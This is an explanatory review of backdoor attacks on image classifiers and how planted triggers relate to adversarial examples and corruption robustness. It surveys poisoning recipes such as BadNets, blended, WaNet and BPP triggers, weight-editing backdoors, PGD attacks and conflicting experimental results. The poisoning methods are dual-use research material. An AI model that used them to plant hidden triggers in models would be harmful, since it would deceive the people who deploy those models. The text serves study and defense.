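# How planted backdoors change a model's adversarial vulnerability and its robustness to distribution shift

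## Planted triggers, adversarial examples and natural corruptions

A backdoor is a hidden response that someone has planted in a machine-learning model. The model works normally on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, the model gives an output that the attacker chose in advance. Research on how backdoors interact with other weaknesses deals mostly with image classifiers, which are neural networks that assign a picture one label from a fixed list. These classifiers also fail in two other well-known ways. Someone can compute a tiny change to a picture that makes the model err, and the altered picture is called an adversarial example. Damage such as noise, blur or fog can also cause errors without an attacker.

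### Planting a backdoor

CIFAR-10, a standard research collection, holds 50,000 photographs for training and 10,000 for testing, each 32 by 32 pixels and each in one of ten classes such as truck, frog and bird. Suppose an attacker wants a classifier for these pictures to answer "bird" whenever a small black-and-white pattern, three pixels by three, sits in the corner. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave the standard recipe in *BadNets*. The attacker copies some training pictures at random, say 500, pastes the pattern into the corner of each copy, changes the label to "bird" and adds the copies to the training set. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, write the pasting step as

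$$T(x) = x \odot (1-m) + p \odot m,$$

where $x$ is the picture, $p$ holds the pattern, the mask $m$ is 1 on the nine corner pixels and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel.

Training then runs as usual. It adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to make the total loss, a measure of how wrong the model's answers are, as small as possible:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{\text{clean}} L(f_\theta(x), y) + \sum_{\text{poisoned}} L(f_\theta(T(x)), \text{bird}).$$

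The poisoned training set contains trucks labeled "truck" and trucks with a corner pattern labeled "bird". Only the pattern distinguishes the two groups, so a model has to use it to classify both as labeled. In the traffic-sign classifiers that Gu and his co-authors poisoned, some neurons became active only when the trigger was present. Later work calls these backdoor neurons.

Two numbers describe the result: clean accuracy and the attack success rate (ASR). Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test pictures that the finished model labels correctly, so a model that gets 9,400 of 10,000 right has a clean accuracy of 94%. The ASR is the share of non-bird test pictures that the model labels "bird" once the pattern is stamped on them. If 1,000 of the test pictures show birds and the model labels 8,910 of the other 9,000 "bird" when stamped, the ASR is 99%. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*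 (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) defines the rate this way. The review *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) does not exclude the target class from its definition. Under that definition, a model with no backdoor that ignored the pattern would still have an ASR of about 10%, because a tenth of the test pictures are birds.

High accuracy on clean data hides the attack from a buyer who tests the model only on such data. Gu and colleagues used a single bright pixel as the trigger to poison a handwritten-digit classifier, once for each of the 90 ways to mislabel one digit as another. The error rate on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and at most 0.09% of the triggered digits failed to get the attacker's label.

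The trigger need not be a patch. Six kinds recur in the experiments:

- Patch (BadNets): a small fixed pattern replaces the pixels in one spot.
- Blended image: Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, mix a second picture $k$, such as a Hello Kitty cartoon or random noise, faintly into the whole input, as $\alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$.
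- Sinusoidal stripe (SIG): Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, add faint stripes $\Delta \sin(2\pi j f/m)$, where $j$ is the pixel's column, $m$ the number of columns, $f$ the frequency and $\Delta$ the strength.
- Warping (WaNet): Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, bend the picture slightly along one fixed, smooth field of random offsets and add no new content.
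- Colour quantization (BPP): Wang, Zhai and Ma (2022), in *BppAttack*, round each colour value to one of 32 levels in place of the usual 256, and spread the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels (dithering) so that no bands show.
- Input-dependent trigger: in Nguyen and Tran's 2020 attack a second network draws a different trigger for every picture, and a trigger made for one picture should not work on another.

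The subtle triggers work about as well as the crude ones. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues report 94.54% clean accuracy and a 99.91% attack success rate for colour quantization, and 94.15% and 99.55% for warping. Their benign model has 94.88% clean accuracy.

WaNet, BPP and the input-dependent attack also change the training procedure. WaNet's training includes images with other warps under their correct labels, so that only the chosen warp activates the backdoor. The input-dependent attack does the same with mismatched triggers. BPP's training also includes adversarial examples aimed at the target class, as negative examples, to stop the model from treating such perturbations as the trigger. If one of these models is more or less vulnerable than a benign one, the difference may come mostly from the extra training rather than from the backdoor itself.

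Relabelling trucks as birds, known as dirty-label poisoning, leaves evidence that anyone who looks through the training set can spot. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters only pictures whose labels are already right, here the birds. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, still divides most of the literature into these two families. Clean-label poisoning is harder to make work. A bird with a patch in the corner is still plainly a bird, so training on it does little to make the model rely on the patch. Turner and colleagues tried adding only a patch and found that even at 25% poisoning, only one class exceeded a 50% attack success rate.

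One remedy is to poison more images. Barni and colleagues found that their attack on handwritten digits weakened quickly when they poisoned less than a fifth of the target class, whereas by their estimate dirty-label attacks need 1–4% of samples. Turner and colleagues instead made the birds harder to recognize before adding the patch, for example with adversarial perturbations computed on a separate model, so that the patch became the easier feature to learn. Researchers were thus using adversarial examples to plant backdoors by 2019, before anyone had done much to measure how the two affect each other.

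### Adversarial examples and their budget

An adversarial example needs no access to training. The attacker takes a finished model and a picture and searches for a small change that makes the model err. The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made the yardstick in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Each step computes

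$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which to change each colour value in the picture to raise the loss on the correct label $y$. The sign function keeps only this direction, so each value moves by the same small step $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ then moves any value that has left the allowed set $S$ around the original picture back into it. The attacker repeats this tens of times, often from several random starting points.

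The allowed set is usually a box in which no colour value may move by more than a budget $\varepsilon$. Work on CIFAR-10 commonly uses $\varepsilon = 8/255$. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget allows eight steps up or down, about 3% of the range, for each of the image's 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). People hardly notice a change of that size. Triggers can make larger or smaller changes, so size does not distinguish them from adversarial perturbations. A black-and-white patch moves its nine pixels much further than eight steps, while a trigger that rounds the image to 32 colour levels moves no value by more than about four steps, before dithering.

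The formula above describes an untargeted attack, which moves the model's prediction away from the correct label and accepts any wrong one. In a targeted attack, the attacker replaces $y$ with the label he wants and steps down the gradient to lower the loss on that label. Because an untargeted attack doesn't specify which wrong class the model should predict, an experimenter can count how many errors fall into each class.

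Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. If it classifies 4,600 of 10,000 pictures correctly after PGD, its robust accuracy is 46%. Mądry and colleagues reached this figure on CIFAR-10 with adversarial training, in which the model learns from adversarial examples with their correct labels. An ordinary network usually scores near zero at 8/255. Robust accuracy depends on the attack as much as on the model, and a model that scores well against a weak attack can score lower against a stronger one.

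PGD makes a fresh perturbation for each picture. A universal adversarial perturbation is a single pattern $\delta$ that fools the model on many pictures, and the attacker finds it by optimizing over a whole collection at once:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

An adversarial patch is similar, but it is visible and confined to one region of the picture. To someone who sees only the model's inputs and outputs, both look much like a backdoor. Gao and colleagues call the universal patch a "ghost" backdoor because the effect exists in a model that nobody tampered with. They list two differences from a planted backdoor: the attacker can choose any trigger, whereas the universal patch depends on the model, and triggers usually succeed more often, especially when the attacker wants the model to predict a particular class.

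Neither difference is clear-cut. Success rates vary by degree, and someone who has only the finished model has no record of whether a pattern was freely chosen. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, note that the backdoor literature mostly overlooks the connection to adversarial examples. They even consider the pixel-pattern backdoor worse for an attacker, who has to change the model as well as the input to get the same effect. However, the backdoor pattern can be much smaller, down to a single pixel on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Some benign models also contain patterns that send many inputs to one class, which researchers call natural backdoors.

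### Robust and non-robust features

Why can a change that people barely see flip a model's answer? Andrew Ilyas and co-authors proposed an influential explanation in 2019. They treat a feature as any function $g$ that turns a picture into a number. In a two-class problem with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, $\mathbb{E}[y\,g(x)] \ge \rho$ for some $\rho > 0$. It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst perturbation in the allowed set:

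$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta \in S} y\,g(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma \quad\text{for some } \gamma > 0.$$

A useful non-robust feature helps predict the label, but a small adversarial perturbation can make it misleading. The outline of a beak is probably robust, while a faint texture pattern that is more common in photographs of birds may well not be. Training still picks up the texture because it helps classify new photographs.

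Their best-known experiment supports the claim that such features carry real information. They perturbed training pictures toward a wrong class, labeled them as that class, and trained a new model only on these pictures. Nearly every label looked wrong to a person, but the new model still did far better than chance on ordinary test pictures with correct labels.

A trigger is also a feature in this sense. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that adversarial and backdoor attacks both add something to the input that the model treats as evidence for a class, but the adversarial attacker has to find that feature, while the backdoor attacker installs it. The analogy is imperfect because non-robust features also predict the class in unpoisoned data, whereas the corner patch predicts "bird" only in the training set that the attacker altered.

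### Natural corruptions

Natural corruptions degrade an image without being optimized against the model. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich built the usual benchmarks, ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C, in 2019 by applying fifteen kinds of corruption to existing test images, each at five levels of severity. The kinds include noise, blur, weather effects such as fog, and digital effects such as JPEG compression. Fog, for example, is a haze at level 1 and hides much of the scene at level 5. Researchers report accuracy for each kind and level, or the average over all 75 combinations. Corruptions are one form of distribution shift, which is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on.

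Testing a backdoored model under corruption involves measuring both its accuracy on pictures without the trigger and its ASR when the corruption is applied after the trigger. Blur, for instance, can smear a nine-pixel patch. Appearance doesn't reliably distinguish triggers from corruptions here either. The benchmarks include an elastic distortion similar to the WaNet warp, and colour-quantization triggers resemble the side effects of image compression. A warp becomes a trigger when someone trains the model to predict a chosen class for pictures warped that way.

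### Who makes the change, when, and knowing what

| Input change | Who makes it | When | With what knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted trigger | An attacker, who picks the pattern | Before or during training, and again when he uses it on an input | Anything from none of the model or its training data to full control of training |
| Adversarial perturbation | An attacker, who computes the pattern | After training | The model's gradients, its answers to queries, or a similar model to practise on |
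| Natural corruption | Nobody: weather, cameras, file formats | In use | None |

The attackers in the first row differ widely in what they know and control. The attacker in Chen and colleagues' study knows neither the model nor its training set, but achieved an ASR above 90% on a face-recognition system with about 50 poisoned images. The WaNet and BPP attackers run the whole training process. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's attacker only adds malicious code to the loss computation and never sees the data or the finished model.

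An attacker with that much influence over training can also control the model's other weaknesses to some extent. To get past a detector that looks for unusually small adversarial patches, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained their backdoored ImageNet model to resist such patches. The detector then found a larger patch in this model than in a benign one, though the model's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points. A backdoor may therefore have no single effect on adversarial vulnerability, and results will depend on who planted it and how.

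Clean accuracy and ASR measure a model's behavior only on unmodified and triggered inputs. A backdoored model can match its benign counterpart on clean inputs and still differ on inputs close to the clean ones. Does planting a trigger change how the model fails under adversarial perturbations and natural corruptions? And if a universal perturbation can do to a benign model what a trigger does to a backdoored one, are these two kinds of weakness, or one kind that is sometimes planted deliberately?

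## Adversarial attacks on clean images: how many succeed and which class they reach

Suppose an experimenter runs PGD against a backdoored model and a benign one, using the same 10,000 clean test images, none of which contains the trigger. The backdoored model might misclassify more of the attacked images, and so have lower robust accuracy, or it might misclassify the same number but assign more of them to the backdoor's target class.

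A backdoor can change which class adversarial attacks reach without changing how many succeed, or the reverse. If a backdoored model and a benign one both misclassify all 10,000 pictures, both have a robust accuracy of zero, even if one labels 4,000 of the pictures "bird" and the other only 1,000. A backdoored model might also fail more often than a benign one while its errors spread evenly over the classes.

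The two effects may still share a cause. If planting the trigger brings the region of inputs that the model classifies as "bird" closer to ordinary pictures of trucks, a smaller perturbation would push a truck into that region. Robust accuracy would then fall at small budgets, and the extra errors would be birds. At a large budget, the model would have misclassified the truck even without the backdoor, so robust accuracy would not differ and the backdoor would only change which wrong label the model gives.

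### How many attacks succeed

There is little direct evidence on whether a backdoor lowers robust accuracy, partly because an ordinary network already scores near zero at the usual budget of 8/255, so a backdoor can hardly make it worse. To see a difference, an experimenter would need to use budgets small enough that the benign model still classifies many images correctly, or record the smallest perturbation that changes the model's prediction for each image. The three class-count experiments below don't fill this gap, because only one includes a benign model, and it compares which labels the errors get, not how many errors there are.

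For a fair comparison, the benign model should have the same architecture and training length as the backdoored one, and about the same clean accuracy. If the backdoor is WaNet or BPP, the benign model should also get the extra training that these attacks involve. The comparison needs more than one model of each kind, because networks trained from different random starting points differ somewhat even without a backdoor.

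Comparing even a well-matched pair of models can't separate two effects of poisoning. Poisoning teaches the model to respond to the trigger, but it also trains the model on thousands of mislabeled images, and either could change how the model behaves near clean inputs. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2021) plants the backdoor by editing the weights of an already trained benign network, which adds the trigger response without training on mislabeled images.

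In outline, the attacker first switches off the network's neurons one at a time to find those whose loss doesn't reduce accuracy on about 100 sample pictures. From these he picks the neurons that respond most differently to pictures with and without the trigger, usually 3–10% of the neurons in a layer. He scales the weights leading into them until their activity on triggered and clean pictures overlaps by less than 1%, then lowers their biases so that they stay at about zero on clean pictures, and then strengthens their connections to the output for the target class. For some of the networks, including those for CIFAR-10, he also optimizes the trigger pattern to make triggered and clean activity easier to separate.

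The edited models perform about as well as poisoned ones. Hong and colleagues compared the two using a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. With a random-pixel trigger, both had 91% clean accuracy, and the attack success rate was 99% after poisoning and 96% after editing. With a watermark trigger, both had 91% clean accuracy and a 100% attack success rate. Poisoning a model required altering 5–20% of the training images.

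Earlier work had suggested that poisoning has side effects a defender could look for, such as errors that favour certain classes. Hong and colleagues found no such bias in their edited models, and they write that poisoned models may have it. So a backdoor can work nearly every time its trigger appears without biasing the model's other errors toward the target class. If poisoned models do show this bias, it probably comes from how training planted the backdoor rather than from the backdoor itself.

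This comparison between poisoned and edited models calls for caution. An edited network starts out benign and keeps most of its original weights, so it may have kept the benign network's behavior near clean images. That makes it a decent but imperfect substitute for a benign model. If a poisoned model turned out less robust than an edited one, we couldn't tell whether poisoning had weakened the first or editing had strengthened the second.

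The other reason is that Hong and colleagues lowered the biases to protect the backdoor from fine-tuning, which is further training on clean data. A neuron that outputs zero on clean pictures passes no gradient back, so fine-tuning doesn't change its incoming weights. But PGD uses the same kind of gradient to change a picture. When it starts from a clean picture, that gradient may carry no information about the route through the edited neurons, so PGD could miss the edited backdoor even if it is close by.

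### The case for a pull toward the target class

The claim that adversarial errors lean toward the target class rests mainly on *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (Niu, Sun and colleagues, 2024), which extends a 2023 paper by the same group. In 2020, Ali Borji had already proposed using adversarial examples to detect backdoors, by attacking a suspect model and comparing the resulting images with those from a reference model to make the trigger's location visible.

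Niu and colleagues ran an untargeted attack with 10,000 random CIFAR-10 images on a backdoored network whose backdoor target was class 0. More than 40% of the adversarial examples were classified as class 0. When they attacked a benign network, its errors were spread almost evenly across the classes.

Forty percent is about four times the share expected by chance. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so a misclassified picture can receive any of nine wrong labels. If errors from the other classes spread evenly, about 11% would reach the target class. The expected share of all attacked pictures is 10% if the count includes pictures that already belong to the target class, since those can't be misclassified into it.

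Niu and colleagues summarize their result in a diagram where attacks on a backdoored model always move images toward the target class. However, their main figure for how many adversarial examples get the target label is just over 40%, so more than half may get some other label.

The experiment used each of the ten classes as the target in turn, which is its greatest strength. The most common wrong label changed with the target each time. This matters because some classes may attract more errors than others in any model. If adversarial images of trucks, ships and birds all tended to be classified as airplanes, an experiment with airplanes as the only target would seem to show a backdoor effect when there was none. Rotating the target rules this out, as does the comparison with the benign network.

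Niu and colleagues also tested a second kind of backdoor, all-to-all, in which the trigger makes the model assign each image to the class after its own, so class 0 becomes class 1. No single class should then collect the errors, and a bias toward the backdoor would be visible only in separate error counts for each original class. In those counts, the most common wrong label was still the one the trigger would have produced. They report the same pattern for patch, blended, sinusoidal and warping triggers. It also held on a traffic-sign dataset and on ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes.

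Even when the benign network's errors are spread evenly across classes in total, each image may be more likely to get some wrong labels than others. Attacked cats may mostly become dogs and attacked trucks mostly cars, and the totals could still be even because most classes have some close neighbour. An untargeted attack on a benign model therefore doesn't give each image a random label from the ten classes, so "chance" is only a convenient reference point in these comparisons. A benign model attacked in the same way would be a better one.

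### A test that found the opposite

In March 2026, two papers reported conflicting counts of the classes that adversarial attacks reach. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) started with an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18, a common convolutional network. They fine-tuned it for up to 20 epochs (passes through the data) on poisoned CIFAR-10 images, with class 0 as the target. They made four versions, with patch, blended, warping and input-dependent triggers, and attacked them using untargeted PGD with a budget of 8/255, 20 steps and a step size of 2/255.

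The attacks succeeded on most images, but class 0, the backdoor's target, was among the classes they reached least often. For the WaNet warp, only 1.03% of the results were in the target class. If the backdoor had made no difference and the errors had been spread evenly, the figure would have been around 10%, so this is more than a failure to replicate a weak effect.

The experiment can't show what kept errors out of class 0. Abad and colleagues suggest that the backdoor region is not near most inputs, so an untargeted attack crosses some other boundary first. This could explain why the share isn't high, but it doesn't obviously explain why it is so far below an even spread. Perhaps class 0 (airplane in CIFAR-10) attracts few errors in this network with or without a backdoor. Abad and colleagues had benign versions of the same network, with a clean accuracy of 79.04% against 78.90% for the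 backdoored ones. However, they report no untargeted attack on the benign versions, and they didn't vary the backdoor's target class.

With the same budget, a *targeted* PGD attack toward the target class, class 0, succeeded on 99.07% of images for the warping backdoor, 98.18% for the patch, and only 22.34% for the input-dependent trigger. Success in a targeted attack isn't in itself evidence of a backdoor, since such attacks usually work on undefended benign networks too. But it does mean that a low count under untargeted PGD doesn't indicate whether the class is within reach. Abad and colleagues conclude that a defender can't take the absence of errors in a class as evidence that the class has no backdoor.

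### Mixed results in vision transformers

The other paper, *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026), studies vision transformers, which cut the picture into square patches and process them as a sequence. The earlier tests of adversarial examples against backdoored models had used convolutional networks. The models were all ViT-B/16 networks downloaded from BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored networks. The attack was again PGD at 8/255, this time with five steps, and the target was again class 0.

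Two of their triggers have not come up before. SSBA hides a different faint pattern in each picture, and TrojanNN is a fixed patch. The table gives the percentage of attacked pictures that ended up in the target class, calculated from their counts per 3,200 pictures. Each cell lists results for models with 1%, 5% and 10% of their training data poisoned.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) |
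|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 14, 15, 20 | 0.6, 5.5, 7.6 | not tested |
| Blended image | 21, 18, 19 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | not tested |
| TrojanNN patch | 18, 20, 18 | 0.6, 0.8, 0.7 | 4.2, 2.9, 3.1 |
| WaNet warp | 11, 35, 38 | 1.9, 1.9, 4.0 | 4.7, 8.0, 4.6 |
| SSBA | 17, 17, 16 | 0.2, 0.0, 0.1 | 3.9, 3.8, 69.5 |
| BPP colour quantization | 32, 59, 21 | 28.9, 31.2, 41.5 | not tested |
| Input-dependent | not tested | 0.5, 0.3, 0.0 | not tested |
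| Even spread | 10 | 1 | 0.5 |

On CIFAR-10, all 18 models put more than 10% of the pictures in the target class, but the median is about 19% and only one model exceeds 40%. Karayalçin and colleagues describe these results as more in line with those of Niu and colleagues, which is true of the direction but not of the size.

The two percentages have slightly different denominators, because the transformer counts are shares of all attacked pictures, including any that the model still classified correctly. This is unlikely to explain the gap, since 19% of all pictures would equal 40% of the errors only if the attack failed on more than half of the pictures. That would be surprising for an undefended network at 8/255, even with only five steps. Attacks on these transformers probably do favour the target class, but about half as strongly as in the earlier convolutional networks, except with the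 warping and colour triggers.

This conclusion is only probable because the experiment had no benign transformer for comparison and did not vary the target class. If class 0 attracts 15–20% of errors in any ViT-B/16 trained on CIFAR-10, then a benign model would produce the same results as the patch, blended and SSBA triggers. It is a little suspicious that four quite different triggers all give between 14% and 21% at every poisoning rate. The WaNet and BPP models, which reach 38% and 59%, are much harder to explain as benign behavior.

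On CIFAR-100 most of the effect disappears. If errors were spread evenly, about one in 99 would reach the target class. The blended, TrojanNN, SSBA and input-dependent backdoors fall below that share, and the warp reaches two to four times it. The BadNets patch reaches 7.6% at the highest poisoning rate, more than seven times the even share. But Karayalçin and colleagues point out that other classes in these models receive similar shares, so a defender who assumed the class with the most errors was the target would often be wrong.

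BPP is the one clear exception, with 29–41% of attacked pictures ending up in a single class out of a hundred. This is odd because BPP's training includes negative examples meant to prevent this. If the BackdoorBench models had that training, it didn't work against untargeted PGD.

Karayalçin and colleagues conclude that the tendency of adversarial attacks to reach the backdoor's target class is largely limited to datasets with few classes, and that PGD can better exploit nearly invisible triggers. The second conclusion fits the results for the warp and BPP triggers and for SSBA on Tiny-ImageNet, but not for SSBA on the other two datasets.

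The number of classes may matter, but it can't be the whole explanation. A fixed threshold such as 40% is harder to reach when there are more classes, so one should compare each result with the share the target would get if errors were spread evenly over the wrong classes. On Tiny-ImageNet, the dataset with the most classes in this set, that share is about one in 199 errors, and the target gets at least five times that in all nine models. One SSBA model there sends 69.5% of attacked pictures to the target, the highest figure of all. Niu and colleagues had already found the target to be the dominant label on ImageNet-1K, which has five times as many classes as Tiny-ImageNet.

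### What could explain the conflict

The two papers of March 2026 disagree most sharply, although both used CIFAR-10, the same budget and the same target class. For the WaNet warp with 10% of the data poisoned, the transformer put 38% of the attacked pictures in class 0, while ResNet-18 put 1% there. The papers share a co-author, Stjepan Picek, but neither discusses the other's counts.

| CIFAR-10 tests | Abad and colleagues | Karayalçin and colleagues |
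|---|---|---|
| Architecture | ResNet-18, convolutional | ViT-B/16, transformer |
| Pretraining | ImageNet, then up to 20 epochs on poisoned data | Ready-made BackdoorBench models |
| Clean accuracy | About 79% | About 95% on average, for models with high ASR |
| ASR | BadNets 97%, input-dependent 88%, blended 84%, WaNet 60% | At least 90% for 12 of 18 models |
| Budget | 8/255 | 8/255 |
| PGD steps | 20 | 5 |
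| Share in target class | Among the lowest of all classes; 1% for WaNet | 11–59% |

The most obvious explanation for the warping-trigger result in ResNet-18 is a weak backdoor. The trigger worked only 60% of the time, and a half-learned trigger might be expected to have little effect on which class adversarial examples reach. The BadNets series on CIFAR-100 seems to support this. As the attack success rate rose from 40% to 79% and then 86%, the share of adversarial examples classified as the target class rose from 0.6% to 5.5% and then 7.6%.

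But other results show that this can't be the main reason. The patch in ResNet-18 had an ASR of 97%, and the model's errors didn't favour the target either. On CIFAR-100 at 5% poisoning, the blended, SSBA, TrojanNN and BPP backdoors all had an ASR of 98% or more, but only the BPP model classified more than 1% of attacked images as the target. A strong trigger response may be necessary for the effect, but it isn't enough to produce it.

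Pretraining could also matter, since a network that starts from ImageNet weights already has many features and may learn the trigger differently from one trained from scratch. It probably can't explain the difference between the two results by itself, because the transformers were very likely pretrained too. They reach about 82% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 with most triggers, which is hard for a vision transformer trained on only 50,000 small images. Pretraining might still explain why both results differ from those of Niu and colleagues. Nobody has trained the same network with and without pretraining, planted the same trigger in both and compared the counts.

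The models also differ a good deal in quality. A clean accuracy of 79% is low for CIFAR-10, where the benign network in the BPP study reached nearly 95%. A network that misclassifies a fifth of unmodified images may have many decision boundaries close to its inputs, so an untargeted attack could cross one of them long before it got near the target class. This would fit Abad and colleagues' explanation, but they didn't vary the length of training to test it.

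The number of PGD steps could matter for a less obvious reason. The usual loss for training classifiers, cross-entropy, is $L = -\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct class. If $z_j$ is the model's score for class $j$ before the scores become probabilities, the gradient that PGD follows is

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{j \neq y} p_j \left(\nabla_x z_j - \nabla_x z_y\right).$$

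Each wrong class $j$ contributes a change to the image that raises its own score relative to the correct class's score, weighted by its current probability $p_j$. At first the wrong classes have small probabilities, and a slight lead is enough to give one of them the largest weight. After a few steps the leading class has most of the weight, and later steps mainly push the image further into that class.

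An untargeted attack therefore favors some wrong classes over others, tending to amplify whatever bias the model had at the start, and it doesn't look for the nearest boundary. Running 20 steps instead of five allows more time for this, but also more time for another class to overtake the leading one once many pixels have reached the limit of the budget. The formula alone doesn't show whether extra steps should raise or lower the count for the target class. Running both attacks on the same model and recording the label after each step would easily settle this, but neither paper does so for clean images.

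Architecture is the most obvious difference, but its effect is the hardest to judge because the training, the accuracy and the number of steps changed with it. Niu and colleagues found the pull toward the target class in convolutional networks, but Abad and colleagues didn't find it in one such network, so a simple contrast between convolutional networks and transformers doesn't fit the evidence.

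The type of trigger does not resolve the disagreement either. All three studies varied it. It did not affect the dominant label in the first study or the lack of bias in the second, but it made a very large difference in the transformers. The CIFAR-100 transformers with warping and BPP triggers also had a clean accuracy of only 71–72% at 5% poisoning, about ten points below the other models. Both attacks change the training procedure, so some of the apparent effect of subtle triggers could come from the unusual training.

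Chance variation between training runs deserves more attention than it has received. The transformer study has one model for each combination of trigger, dataset and poisoning rate, and results at neighbouring rates sometimes differ widely. On CIFAR-10, the share of pictures that reach the target class with BPP goes from 32% to 59% and back to 21% as the poisoning rate rises. On Tiny-ImageNet, the SSBA backdoor sends 3.8% of pictures to the target at 5% poisoning and 69.5% at 10%, while its ASR hardly moves, from 98.9% to 99.3%. Either there is a sharp threshold between the two rates, or the outcome depends heavily on chance in a single training run. If chance is the reason, the gap between 1% and 38% for WaNet models from two laboratories is less of a contradiction than it seems.

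Repeating the ResNet-18 experiment with several random seeds, with each class in turn as the target, and with benign models for comparison would distinguish between most of these possibilities. If the repeat included some perturbation budgets well below 8/255, it would also provide the missing robust accuracy figures with almost no extra work.

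## Why adversarial perturbations can follow the trigger

When attacks on clean images tend to produce the target class, the usual explanation is that the trigger works as a shortcut. Poisoning trains the model to raise its "bird" score sharply whenever a small pattern appears, whatever else is in the image. PGD searches for small changes that raise the loss. If a faint trace of the pattern raises the "bird" score a little, the loss gradient will contain some of the pattern, and PGD will begin to add it to the image.

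The argument depends mostly on that condition, because a network could respond strongly to the whole trigger and not at all to a tenth of it. The gradient at a clean image would then contain no trace of the pattern.

### The linear case

In a linear classifier this problem can't arise. Each class $j$ has a weight vector $w_j$ and a score $z_j = w_j \cdot x$, so a tenth of the trigger always produces a tenth of the response. Niu and colleagues prove a theorem for this case, with logistic regression as the classifier. They assume the following:

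- Each picture has $d$ values and one of $K$ labels, and all the clean training pictures lie in a subspace of fewer than $d$ dimensions.
- The attacker adds one fixed pattern $P$ to $\ell$ training pictures, so that $x^t = x + P$.
- The classifier can separate the clean pictures perfectly, with a margin $\tau > 0$.
- The adversarial perturbation $r$ has a limited budget $\varepsilon$. The paper's appendix states the exact conditions on $\tau$ and $\varepsilon$.

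A rough argument, simpler than a proof, explains why the trigger should turn up in the gradient. Suppose that training starts from zero weights. Each step adds to $w_j$ a positive multiple of every training picture labeled $j$ and a negative multiple of every other picture. The poisoned pictures therefore add $P$ to the weights of the target class and subtract it from the weights of the other classes. If $P$ is at right angles to the subspace of clean pictures, the clean pictures never undo this. For a linear model, the loss gradient from the previous section becomes

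$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{j \neq y} p_j\,(w_j - w_y).$$

The term for the target class contains $P$ with a positive sign, while $P$ largely cancels in the other terms. An untargeted attack therefore moves the picture partly toward the trigger. How far it moves that way depends on $p_j$ for the target class, the probability the model already assigns to "bird".

The theorem puts a lower limit on this part. If $s = \ell|P|^2$ stands for the total strength of the poisoning and $c = \sqrt{2}K/(e^{\tau}+K)$, the limit can be written as

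$$\frac{|r_\perp|}{|r|} \ge \left[1 + \left(\frac{s+c}{(\sqrt{2}-1)\,s}\right)^2\right]^{-1/2}.$$

Here $r_\perp$ is the projection of the perturbation onto the direction of $P$, and the bars stand for length. The left side is 1 if the perturbation points exactly along the trigger and 0 if it has no component in that direction.

Take ten classes, a margin of 2 and a trigger of length 1, which is roughly a three-by-three patch that shifts each of its 27 colour values by a fifth of the range. Then $c$ is about 0.81. One poisoned picture gives a bound of 0.22, ten give 0.36, 500 give 0.382 and 5,000 give 0.383. The bound has almost stopped rising by then, because when $s$ is large it approaches

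$$\frac{\sqrt{2}-1}{\sqrt{(\sqrt{2}-1)^2+1}} = \sin 22.5^\circ \approx 0.383.$$

More poisoning, a stronger trigger or a wider margin brings the bound closer to this ceiling but never past it. The formula also leaves out the number of clean pictures, so it gives the same value for one poisoned picture in ten as for one in 50,000. This makes it a poor guide to how the effect grows with the poisoning rate.

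The theorem shows that the perturbation of a linear classifier has a substantial component along the trigger, but the bound is too weak to support Niu and colleagues' conclusion that the two are "very similar". A share of 0.383 allows an angle of 67.5 degrees between them, and up to 85% of the perturbation's squared length could be perpendicular to the trigger. That share is still far above chance, since a random direction in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 picture would typically have a share of about 0.02. The true share may be much higher than the bound, but the theorem doesn't prove that.

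Another limitation is that, for a patch trigger, the theorem can only describe attacks that limit the perturbation's total length, which lets them concentrate the change on a few pixels. When PGD runs with the usual limit on each colour value, it tends to move all 3,072 values by similar amounts. The share that lies along a 27-value patch is then at most about $\sqrt{27/3072} \approx 0.09$, well below the theorem's bound. Niu and colleagues report that adversarial examples favour the target class under both kinds of limit. If that includes their patch-triggered models, resemblance to the trigger in pixel space can't be the whole explanation.

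### Similar features, or just the same class?

Real networks aren't linear, and a perturbation that looks nothing like the trigger could still produce the same internal response. Niu and colleagues tested for this by comparing features, the numbers that a network's last convolutional layer passes to its final layer. They made adversarial examples against a backdoored network and measured how far each one's features were from those of the same picture with the trigger added, and from those of an adversarial example made from that picture against a benign network.

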